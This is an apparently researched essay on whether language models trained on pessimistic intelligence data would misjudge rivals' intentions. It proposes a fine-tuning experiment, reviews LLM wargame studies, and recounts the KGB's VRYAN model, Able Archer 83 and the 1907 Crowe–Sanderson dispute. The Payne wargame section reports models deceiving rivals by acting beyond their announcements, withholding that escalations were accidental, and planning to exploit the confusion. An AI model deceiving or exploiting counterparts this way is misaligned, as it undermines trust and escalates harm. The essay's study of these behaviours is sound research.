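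These results make it less likely that a few hostile labels would make a language model's judgments pessimistic in general. They also suggest that training on explanations has wider effects than training on answers alone. Intelligence archives contain both, from short files marked "attack preparation" to long assessments arguing that the rival respects only force. The short files may have little effect on how a model judges anything beyond similar cases, but the long assessments might change how it interprets everything the rival does.

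The same narrowness could mislead a developer who tries to remove a hostile bias. If she finds that her model overestimates the threat from exercises like Zapad, she might train it on more exercises of that kind until it passes a test on them. The model may still overestimate the threat from a naval patrol or a missile test, and she would have less reason to check for that.

### How to test it directly

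None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on hostile adversaries and then asked it to assess a new adversary. Researchers could do this without secret data by inventing a few countries and writing 1,000 files about military build-ups, using the proportions from the earlier example about field hospitals.

They would then make four copies of one openly available language model. They would train the first on the files in their natural proportions, and the second on a set in which half the build-ups ended in attacks. The third would get the natural proportions, but with the doubtful cases labelled hostile. The fourth would get files on an unrelated subject, such as factory inspections, to show how much fine-tuning changes a model regardless of subject. The files would need to be similar in length, given what *An Emergent Mirage* found. The researchers would also have to repeat each training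 run several times, save versions of the model during training, and try more than one family of models.

Each copy would then assess new build-ups from the same invented world, where the correct estimate would be about 11 per cent with field hospitals and just under 1 per cent without. If a copy overstated the odds by the same factor with and without them, training had raised its starting estimate, which a developer could correct for. If it overstated the odds much more when field hospitals were present, it had given them too much weight.

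To see how far the bias had spread, the researchers could ask the model about a country that wasn't in the training files, then about a trade dispute, and then about an ambiguous letter from a foreign minister.

Researchers could also test whether the model still responds to good news, such as a rival withdrawing a division from the border. A model that had only started with too high an estimate of the threat would lower it, but one that had learned Dulles's habit of discounting such news would not.

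Finally, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with real countries, because any language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about Russia but none about a country they have just made up.

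## How do current language models judge adversaries in simulated crises?

That experiment would start with an ordinary language model, so it matters how readily such models judge a rival to be hostile before anyone fine-tunes them. Researchers have put many of these models in charge of countries in simulated crises. None of the studies varies the training data, and most record what a model does to a rival, which is only indirect evidence of how it judges the rival's intentions.

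### Early wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of language models in simulated crises. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But the researchers had given some of the countries the goal of changing the world order, so a model that armed against those countries may have judged them correctly.

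*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) added a human comparison by giving language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that models can be more aggressive and that their choices shift when the scenario changes. Developers have long since replaced the models in both of these early studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

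### What three models expected of their rivals

Payne's own experiment is more useful here because it records what each model expected its rival to do. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 descriptions of actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne had given each action a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models couldn't see, and he used these values to compare the forecasts with what the rivals did:

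| Model | Average size of error | Average tilt | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too low | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too high | 8% |

On average, Gemini expected too much aggression, GPT-5.2 expected too little, and Claude was close to neutral, so the models clearly didn't share a tendency to expect the worst. The averages are hard to interpret, though, because the scale is uneven. Only 40 points separate border incursions from air strikes deep inside the rival's territory, while a single step between two nuclear options can exceed 100. Failing badly to predict a few nuclear strikes could therefore outweigh many small overestimates of aggression.

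A model can expect too much aggression on average and still miss the most important attack. Gemini's forecasts were generally high, but GPT-5.2 surprised it in one game with a 20-turn limit after building up a record of doing less than it announced. On turn 19, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which a random accident then turned into full nuclear war.

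A model can also predict an adversary's actions correctly but misjudge the reason for them. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going further than it had announced, but attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne's analysis shows that Claude was doing it on purpose. GPT-5.2 had mistaken deception for incompetence, which is the opposite of assuming hostile intent.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

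Payne's game also included random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving the action one to three steps higher. That model was told about the accident, but its rival was shown only the resulting action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

Payne reports that models interpreted their rivals' accidents as deliberate aggression. He compares this to the human habit of attributing other people's actions to their character when circumstances are the cause. But he supports the claim with two passages from the models' reasoning and doesn't count how often they made this mistake.

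Those passages are weaker evidence of bias than they first appear. In one of them, Gemini noted that Claude had gone beyond its announcements in four of the last five turns. Claude did exceed its announcements on 60 to 70 per cent of turns once its actions reached the middle and upper parts of the scale. If a rival deliberately goes further than it announced on 60 per cent of turns and does so by accident on another 10 per cent, an observer who always assumes intent will be right about six out of seven of those moves.

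The behaviour of the side that had the accident is more worrying. The prompts asked models to consider telling the rival that an escalation was unintended, but no model told its rival this. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote that its accident might have convinced Claude that GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, two peaceful states can remain in conflict because neither knows that a misreading started it, but Payne's models had the information they needed to correct the rival's misreading.

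### Restraint without concessions

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The most peaceful action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices.

The rules gave the models little reason to concede. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. In some briefings, leaders also read that backing down would make them look weak and encourage other challengers. The scoring didn't reward symbolic gestures, but it doesn't fully explain why no model tried one, because a gesture would have lost a model hardly more territory than returning to the start line.

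The tournament shows how rivals treated restraint, but it can't show how they would have interpreted a concession, because no model made one. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly announced moderate actions and carried them out. The other models learned that they could safely pressure it, and it lost every one of these games against them. In a 12-turn game, Claude saw that GPT-5.2 hadn't carried out a nuclear threat and wrote that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

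Claude was treating restraint as weakness, as an expansionist state does in the deterrence model. Both sides were competing for the same territory, so neither wanted only security, and Claude had not misjudged a peaceful rival.

One of Payne's scenarios resembles the situation of an official who receives a worst-case assessment. According to the briefing, there was credible evidence that the rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike, and whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and began by returning its forces to the start line. Its opponent, Gemini, then de-escalated too, although Claude later built up pressure and won. In another game with the same briefing, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear war against GPT-5.2 on the fourth turn.

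One game each, against different opponents, is too little evidence to conclude that Claude questions alarming intelligence and Gemini accepts it. Gemini's opponent, GPT-5.2, had also issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row before Gemini struck. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings, and newer versions have since replaced the models he tested.

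### When the country changes

Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games so they could change one detail at a time. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its responses.

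The researchers also put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Seven of the eight models had their highest rate for North Korea, but Claude chose nuclear options more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

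This test changed the name of the country receiving the advice, but a warning agency would want to know what happens when the rival's name changes. Still, a model that readily recommends nuclear threats to North Korea may also predict that North Korea will make them, and so treat the name itself as a warning sign. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling such differences bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies. In a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

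Some of the same researchers had published a broader test in 2025, the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, models acted most aggressively in that kind of test when they played the United States, and Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, the United States had the lowest average rate.

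These results don't necessarily conflict, since the two tests used different models and the nuclear rate leaves out conventional force. A model advising Washington might readily recommend air strikes but rarely recommend nuclear threats. So a developer who finds no bias about a country in one kind of question has little reason to assume there is none in another.

### The wording and the luck of the draw

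Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the models that the situation endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

A worst-case assessment might well contain a sentence about national survival, so this result gives a rough idea of how one model might respond to another's pessimistic assessment. The effect was modest, and some of it may have come from mentioning the nuclear strike. The researchers always added the two sentences together, so their results can't separate the effects of each.

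The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72 per cent of prompts, and DeepSeek the least, with 25 per cent. The researchers shuffled the options for each run, which may explain some of the variation, but a sound recommendation shouldn't depend on their order.

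An agency that handles a model's inconsistency badly can mistake it for an adversary's hostility. Suppose a warning model has a 10 per cent chance of calling a harmless exercise an attack each time someone asks. If five officers ask independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them gets an alarm, and officers are more likely to pass an alarm up the chain of command than a reassuring answer. Averaging many runs would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't reduce a bias that all the runs shared.

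### When attacking pays

These studies are hard to interpret mainly because a model can attack without having misjudged its rival. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, shows this more clearly than the larger simulations. He had two copies of a model choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, until one attacked or ten rounds had passed. Across GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, 65 per cent of the 80 games ended in an attack.

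Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but a player does best by attacking a rival that does nothing. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, a normal state prefers mutual peace to a successful surprise attack, so it attacks only when it is suspicious enough. In Chupilkin's game, a model certain that its rival was peaceful would still do better by attacking, and the game would end before the rival could retaliate. Some of the models explained their attacks as precautions, but the high attack rate alone is weak evidence of how suspicious they were.

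In another version, the models could send each other messages, and the share of games ending in an attack fell to 42.5 per cent. Most of this drop must have come from the prospect of communication, because almost all of the attacks in both versions came in the first round, and a model could read its rival's messages only from the second round onward. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a model would believe a conciliatory message.

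### Asking about intent directly

In two studies from November 2026, models judged why someone did something harmful or accusatory, and neither study found that models generally assume the worst. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a set of foreign-policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues had run with people in 2022. In one, participants read about a damaging military incident and judged whether the other side had acted with hostile intent. Only some versions mentioned deaths.

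People were more likely to see hostile intent in an incident when it caused deaths, although the death toll is a poor guide to whether anyone meant it to happen. GPT-4o made the same mistake when it played individual survey respondents and when it simulated groups in which a leader made the final decision. When several copies of GPT-4o discussed the incident as equals, deaths had no detectable effect on their judgments, while human groups still showed one.

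The transcripts suggest that the scenario's wording contributed to the simulated advisers' caution, so different wording might have produced a less cautious discussion. The advisers kept returning to the scenario's phrase "without further information" and proposed mechanical failure or an accident as possible causes. In one group that had read about fatalities, most advisers ended up rating deliberate hostility as unlikely or somewhat unlikely. The researchers selected these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

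The copies of GPT-4o agreed with one another more than people did. In the groups that Zhu and colleagues could compare, the spread of final opinions about intent was roughly half that of the human groups. An agency that asked several copies of one model to check each other's work might therefore take their agreement for independent confirmation. (This comparison covers only 133 of 495 eligible pairs of groups, because many of the simulated groups had unusable answers.)

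Another experiment tested whether participants liked a proposal less when it came from an adversary, a tendency similar to Dulles's habit of discounting Soviet concessions. The source of the proposal made no significant difference to people answering alone, or to GPT-4o when it played survey respondents. It did affect GPT-4o when the model was given no role. In simulated groups with a leader, the effect was in the opposite direction from the human estimate.

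Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a more consistent pattern in newer models. In their story, a doctor discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. When the doctor reported this, models were less likely than people to think he was acting out of self-interest or a wish to harm his colleague. This was true of Google's Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1.

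A model could give generous answers because its training discourages accusations, even if its internal processing pointed to malice. Wu and Shi tested for this in Gemma, whose internal activity they could measure. They trained simple detectors to recognise each motive from that activity and compared the readings with the model's ratings. The readings for malicious motives were as low as the ratings, so the ratings didn't seem to hide a harsher internal judgement. The ratings did overstate good motives, with higher scores for duty and concern for others than the detectors gave.

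One added sentence was enough to make Gemma's answers much less generous. In a similar story about misleading insurance advice, people explained in their own words why an employee had acted as he did, and between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of them mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues. At most 1 per cent of Gemma's answers did. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair had little effect.

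An intelligence file on a rival state usually describes many grudges. If models judge states as they judge this employee, an ordinary model might start with a mild view of the rival and abandon it as soon as it read the file. The choice of background material would then matter a great deal, even without fine-tuning. The comparison has limits, because exposing fraud is admirable in a way that moving troops to a border isn't, and a model may be much less generous toward a government with a record of invasions.

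### A test on a real crisis

Unlike a simulation, a real crisis has no written scenario, and most of the signs are ambiguous. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the war that began in the Middle East at the end of February 2026, after the models had finished training. It gave them only the news that was public at each of 11 moments, from just before the first strikes to early March, and asked them 42 questions about what would happen next.

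The models often gave more weight to practical evidence, such as how much a government had already invested in a military deployment, than to politicians' statements. Some predicted escalation before the fighting started. They were more reliable about economics and logistics than about political signals between several governments, where intent is hardest to judge. *EvolveCast*, a 2025 study the researchers cite, found that models usually change their forecasts too little when new evidence arrives. A warning model with that fault would be slow to lower its estimate of a rival's hostility, even if the rival began to withdraw.

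Predicting escalation was correct in this case, but because the case was a war, the test can't show whether the models raise false alarms. Checking a warning model only against Pearl Harbor would have the same weakness. The researchers would need to give the same models the news from a crisis like Zapad-2025, up to a point when the troops were still at the border, and see whether the models predicted an attack that never came.

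## What happened when the KGB built a computer model to predict a surprise attack?

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, started using a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. It called the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Nearly everything outsiders know about how the model worked comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released the review in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

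### A score out of 100

VRYAN held 40,000 pieces of data, each with its own weight. The Board never saw the list, but it heard that the data covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and Soviet planners supplied secret figures on the state budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. Once a month the KGB sent the results to the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country.

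The model scored the Soviet Union's overall power against that of the United States, which was always set at 100. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they would have preferred 70. Some in the KGB had hoped that new technology would gradually raise the score, but by 1984 it was down to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were supposed to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

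The review also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40. The words just before the claim are blacked out, so readers can't tell who made it. The claim also fits poorly with the review's findings that VRYAN apparently had no link to military plans and that no evidence showed the Politburo making contingency plans based on it.

Fixing American power at 100 made the score hard to interpret. It would fall if the United States bought more missiles, but also if the Soviet economy shrank and the Americans did nothing new. The score measured the two countries' relative strength, not what the United States wanted.

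The KGB's analysts themselves assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. Better data would have made the score more accurate, but the analysts would still have needed this assumption to treat a low score as a warning of war.

The KGB could have checked its model against the early Cold War. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and stayed well ahead for years afterwards, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union. One case doesn't prove much, but the model was based on the Second World War and left this case out.

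Even Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, seems to have doubted the assumption. In July 1981 he told the head of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but weren't willing to start one. He thought they wanted superiority so they could force the Soviet Union into "checkmate" without fighting. He added, "Maybe I am wrong", according to the National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. If Andropov's first thought was right, a score of 45 indicated a risk of coercion rather than attack.

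The Board thought that reliance on VRYAN was probably a major factor in Soviet fears, but it couldn't establish how much the model influenced the Politburo. It suspected that a numerical score appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

### Reporting what nobody believed

The KGB also sent people to look for signs of an attack. In May 1981 Andropov told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The effort that followed is usually called Operation RYAN, although some documents use RYAN and VRYAN interchangeably.

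In February 1983, KGB headquarters in Moscow sent its London office a list of seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where British leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Headquarters told them that an attack would probably come disguised as an exercise, which gave them a reason to suspect any exercise before it began.

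One of the London officers, Oleg Gordievsky, was secretly working for the British and defected in 1985. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer recount in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that he called RYAN a "vicious circle". Officers had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it, and the reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

The Board gives examples from the London office. In March 1984 the office sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". It sent another urgent message because a junior officer had heard a BBC report. It also reported a local campaign for blood donors, which Moscow singled out as especially interesting. None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN thought an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. Much of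 this probably came from Gordievsky too, so it may not independently confirm his story.

Moscow asked for a report every two weeks, whether or not there was anything new. These reports would have created a record of quiet periods, which might have helped, but the London office often didn't bother to send them.

The list of signs grew to 292 by 1986. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), a history based on archives from across the former Soviet bloc, mentions full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, the closure of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. With a list that long, some signs will nearly always appear for innocent reasons. If each did so in one month out of 50, an ordinary month would produce about six.

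Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, saw part of this problem. Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, written by East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, records that Shapkin warned the Stasi in August 1984 about being deceived by the large number of signs. He said the list should include only steps indispensable for a surprise attack. This rule would have removed some of the weaker signs, but a step that is indispensable for an attack can also happen every week in peacetime.

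### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In that year's script, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. Staff tested new procedures for releasing the weapons and simulated each stage of a rising alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

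The Board describes a Soviet reaction larger than any during earlier Able Archer exercises. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Apart from more than 36 intelligence flights, almost all flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB offices in western Europe to check for signs of an impending nuclear attack.

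Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed the higher alert and recommended against raising American readiness in response. Nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might be afraid of an attack, and the Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". An American alert would have given the KGB officers searching for signs of war a real sign to report.

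The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found it hard to judge how worried they were. It concluded that the United States might have accidentally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

### How Washington explained the fear away

American intelligence had concluded the opposite. In its formal estimates of both May and August 1984, it stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". It treated Soviet talk of war mainly as propaganda meant to discredit American policy and stir up opposition to it abroad.

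This suspicion was reasonable, because Moscow had a motive to exaggerate its fear (it wanted to keep new American missiles out of western Europe) and hadn't put all its forces on alert. But in the May estimate, analysts admitted that they knew too little about what Soviet leaders were thinking. They hadn't been able to examine in detail how Moscow might have interpreted recent NATO exercises. They also assumed that any unit they had no information about had not raised its readiness.

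Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. He made the mistake Butterfield described, forgetting that the other side couldn't see into his mind.

William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Reagan a more worried memorandum in June 1984. He pointed out that many of the Soviet measures were expensive. The army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest, for example, and factories had switched from tractors to tanks. Casey thought these costs made the Soviets' stated concerns more believable.

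The measures made a bluff less likely, but a country preparing to attack would have taken them too. The Soviet army had last withheld its trucks from the harvest in 1968, before it invaded Czechoslovakia. So the measures were better evidence that Moscow was serious than that it was frightened.

The Americans also had poor records of their own military activity. In the spring of 1983, US Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific. American ships and planes had repeatedly approached Soviet territory and turned back at the last minute. An official American history, quoted by the National Security Archive, says these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". But many US officials told the Board that they couldn't match secret American operations with the Soviet activity that might have been a response. A file that describes a Soviet alert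 but omits the American flights before it will make the alert look unprovoked.

### Was there nearly a war?

Miles argues that the 1984 estimates were right and that Able Archer 83 did not come close to causing a war. In his account, RYAN was still a research project at the time. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Many officials also distrusted using computers for this work. One senior party official noted that American systems frequently mistook flocks of geese for a Soviet attack, and thought Soviet systems deserved the same scepticism.

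Soviet and East German officers also knew a great deal about the exercise. An East German report described the script in advance and explained that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to launch.

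The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. But at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Miles adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons, which is when a frightened government should have been most worried. (The Board says only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November.)

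The National Security Archive had defended the opposite view in 2018. It published the texts of Andropov's 1981 speeches, which support Gordievsky's account of how RYAN began. It also pointed to a November 1983 article in which the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. Ustinov may have been writing propaganda, but a Soviet military journal's analysis of NATO's exercises made the same point in February 1984.

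Both sides rely on some of the same witnesses. Viktor Yesin, a general in the Soviet missile forces, told one interviewer that commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. He told another that his forces had gone on "combat alert" and that the chief of the general staff was constantly monitoring events. These statements are compatible, since an officer can think an attack is unlikely and still prepare for one. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that the leaders he served under didn't expect a sudden attack, but named Andropov as a probable exception.

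The argument resumed in February 2021, when the State Department released more documents. *Apocalypse Averted* (Kaplan, 2021) argued that they showed the United States and the Soviet Union had come closer to nuclear war than historians had realised. A month later, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) replied that the scare was a myth. Miles had already objected that American documents mostly show what Americans thought the Soviet leaders believed.

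Miles has the better case on the danger of war in November 1983, and even the National Security Archive says there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. But Soviet leaders may still have been afraid in the years around it. Andropov could have sincerely feared a future attack, and ordered a worldwide search for signs of one, without believing that this exercise was that attack. The KGB's archives in Moscow remain mostly closed, so nobody can say how much he feared one.

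The archives Miles used also contain little about VRYAN's score. He treats RYAN and VRYAN as one project and doesn't discuss the 100-point scale. There may have been two systems, an older model of the balance of power and an unfinished one for processing reports from agents. Wolf's note fits this, because it shows that the KGB was still revising its list of signs and planning its computer systems in August 1984. Gordievsky also described a large computer model that assigned numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors, but he placed it in the defence ministry, not the KGB. It is therefore fairly likely that some such model existed, but the details of VRYAN's scale depend on sources that the US government has kept secret.

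### When the attack didn't come

The fear faded within about a year. By the middle of 1984, KGB officers in London and Moscow could tell that headquarters was asking for RYAN reports mostly out of habit. In January 1985, an officer visiting from London tried to discuss the subject with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with "a strong Russian expletive". The Board thought the fear had faded partly because the attack hadn't come, although some of the most suspicious leaders had also died or lost their jobs.

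The people running a system built to expect the worst did eventually learn from quiet years, but the system was slower to change. The KGB was still compiling monthly RYAN summaries in April 1989, after the two sides had agreed to destroy a class of nuclear missiles, and the search for signs of attack still ranked third among its priorities when the Board wrote its review.

### How VRYAN compares with a trained model

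As far as outsiders know, experts chose VRYAN's factors and weights by hand, and it didn't learn from labelled examples of attacks and exercises. It wasn't machine learning in the modern sense, so it can't show whether a lopsided training set biases a model toward predicting attacks. Its output may have been a fair measure of Soviet weakness. The expectation of an attack came from the analysts' assumption about what a stronger America would do, and from their choice of a world war as the precedent.

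That assumption was at least easy to find, because anyone could state it in a sentence and argue with it. A language model fine-tuned on old intelligence files could learn the same assumption without anyone writing it down, and its developers might discover it only by testing the model on cases where a stronger country left a weaker one alone.

Operation RYAN is closer to the problem of worst-case data because it selected evidence that fit an attack and labeled it accordingly. When Moscow obtained a NATO document calling for better communications in a crisis, it told the London office that this was a "significant sign of preparations for a sudden nuclear missile attack", although better communications would also help NATO avoid starting a war by accident. If the KGB had kept such reports to train a later model, the training data would have included the document as an example of a country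 preparing to attack.

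## What do other intelligence errors show about expecting the worst?

In 1907 two British officials wrote conflicting explanations of the same long series of German acts, many of them as ambiguous as the NATO document that alarmed the KGB. Their papers show how much the label an event gets can depend on who assigns it.

### Two explanations of Germany

On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, completed a memorandum on Britain's relations with France and Germany. Gooch and Temperley (1928) printed it in full, with a reply by one of Crowe's colleagues, in *British Documents on the Origins of the War 1898-1914*.

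Crowe reviewed twenty years of Britain's quarrels with Germany, mostly over colonies, and blamed them on German aggressiveness. He compared Germany's conduct since 1890 to that of a "professional blackmailer", who demands more each time the victim pays. He recommended that Britain be courteous but firmly refuse one-sided bargains. He argued that France had also kept pressing Britain for concessions until Britain refused to give way at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898. Six years later the two countries signed a friendly agreement. Crowe was applying the deterrence model long before Jervis described it.

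Thomas Sanderson, who had retired a year earlier as the Foreign Office's most senior official, wrote a reply to the memorandum. He disputed some of Crowe's facts, but mostly his explanations. Crowe then defended himself in the margins of Sanderson's reply.

| What Germany did | Crowe's explanation | Sanderson's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Took colonies in Africa in the 1880s | Deception and hostility toward Britain | Bismarck, the chancellor, opposed colonies but gave in to public demand |
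| Befriended the Transvaal, a Boer republic at odds with Britain | Blackmail, which Britain ended by paying | Hard bargaining for a share of Portugal's colonies |
| Protested when Britain seized German mail ships during the Boer War | An excuse for anti-British agitation | Rude but partly justified, since thorough searches of two ships found nothing |

In 1898 Britain and Germany secretly agreed which Portuguese colonies each might eventually claim. Germany then lost interest in the Transvaal, and Sanderson described its conduct during the Boer War as "perfectly correct". Crowe wrote beside this passage that German hostility "had been bought off". Dulles explained away Soviet concessions similarly, though Crowe could at least cite the 1898 agreement as evidence.

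The two men even disagreed about whether one friendly act had taken place. Sanderson believed that Germany had turned down a Russian invitation to press mediation on Britain during the war, while Crowe thought Germany had sounded out Russia and France about attacking Britain. A file on the episode would therefore have described German restraint or a German plot, depending on which man wrote it.

Sanderson put much of Germany's behaviour down to insecurity. The German Empire was only 35 years old and lay between two powerful, discontented neighbours. In 1894, for example, Germany objected to a British agreement over the Congo that would have put Britain on the western border of German East Africa, which already had British territory to the north and south-west. Sanderson also wrote that to a foreigner reading British newspapers, the British Empire must seem like a "huge giant sprawling over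 the globe", which screamed whenever anybody came near its gouty fingers and toes.

Crowe was more careful than his blackmailer comparison suggests. He saw that if Germany had a secret plan to destroy British power, it should have kept Britain friendly, and it plainly hadn't. So he offered a second hypothesis, that Germany wanted trade and influence and had no fixed plan beyond that. But he argued that the British government didn't have to choose between them, because a Germany that grew strong by accident would be as dangerous as one that had planned it.

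His treatment of the German navy shows what he lost by not deciding. He first wrote that a plan for dominance was perhaps the only consistent explanation of why Germany kept building a great fleet. Three pages later he wrote that Germany would be wise to build as powerful a navy as it could afford under either hypothesis. If that is true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the fleet is hardly evidence of a plan.

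The two men were surprisingly close on policy. Sanderson, like Crowe, opposed concessions without something in return. Crowe didn't want to stop Germany from expanding its trade or building ships. When Sanderson warned against leading Germany to expect British opposition wherever it tried to expand, Crowe replied that he had said practically the same.

Their superiors nevertheless treated the two papers differently. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, called Crowe's memorandum "most valuable" and sent it to the prime minister and other ministers. Charles Hardinge, Sanderson's successor, remarked that Sanderson had "taken up the cudgels for Germany" and proposed to do nothing more with his reply. The Foreign Office didn't print the reply for confidential circulation until September 1908. A training set built from the papers ministers received in early 1907 would have included Crowe's labels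 but not Sanderson's.

The First World War seemed to prove Crowe right. In March 1917 a minister praised his "extremely able" memorandum in Parliament (Hansard, 1917). But historians still argue about what Germany wanted. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer accused Germany of starting a preventive war, though opinion has since swung back slightly, according to DW's *Historians Split on German WWI Role*. Even in Fischer's account, Germany's leaders feared growing British and Russian strength. Other historians, such as Niall Ferguson and John Charmley, have criticised Grey's policy instead (OUPblog).

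The outbreak of war in 1914 couldn't settle the argument between Crowe and Sanderson, because Britain had by then followed a firm policy toward Germany for several years. Crowe may have been right about German aims from the start, or the policy he favoured may have helped to create the aims he described.

### The missile gap

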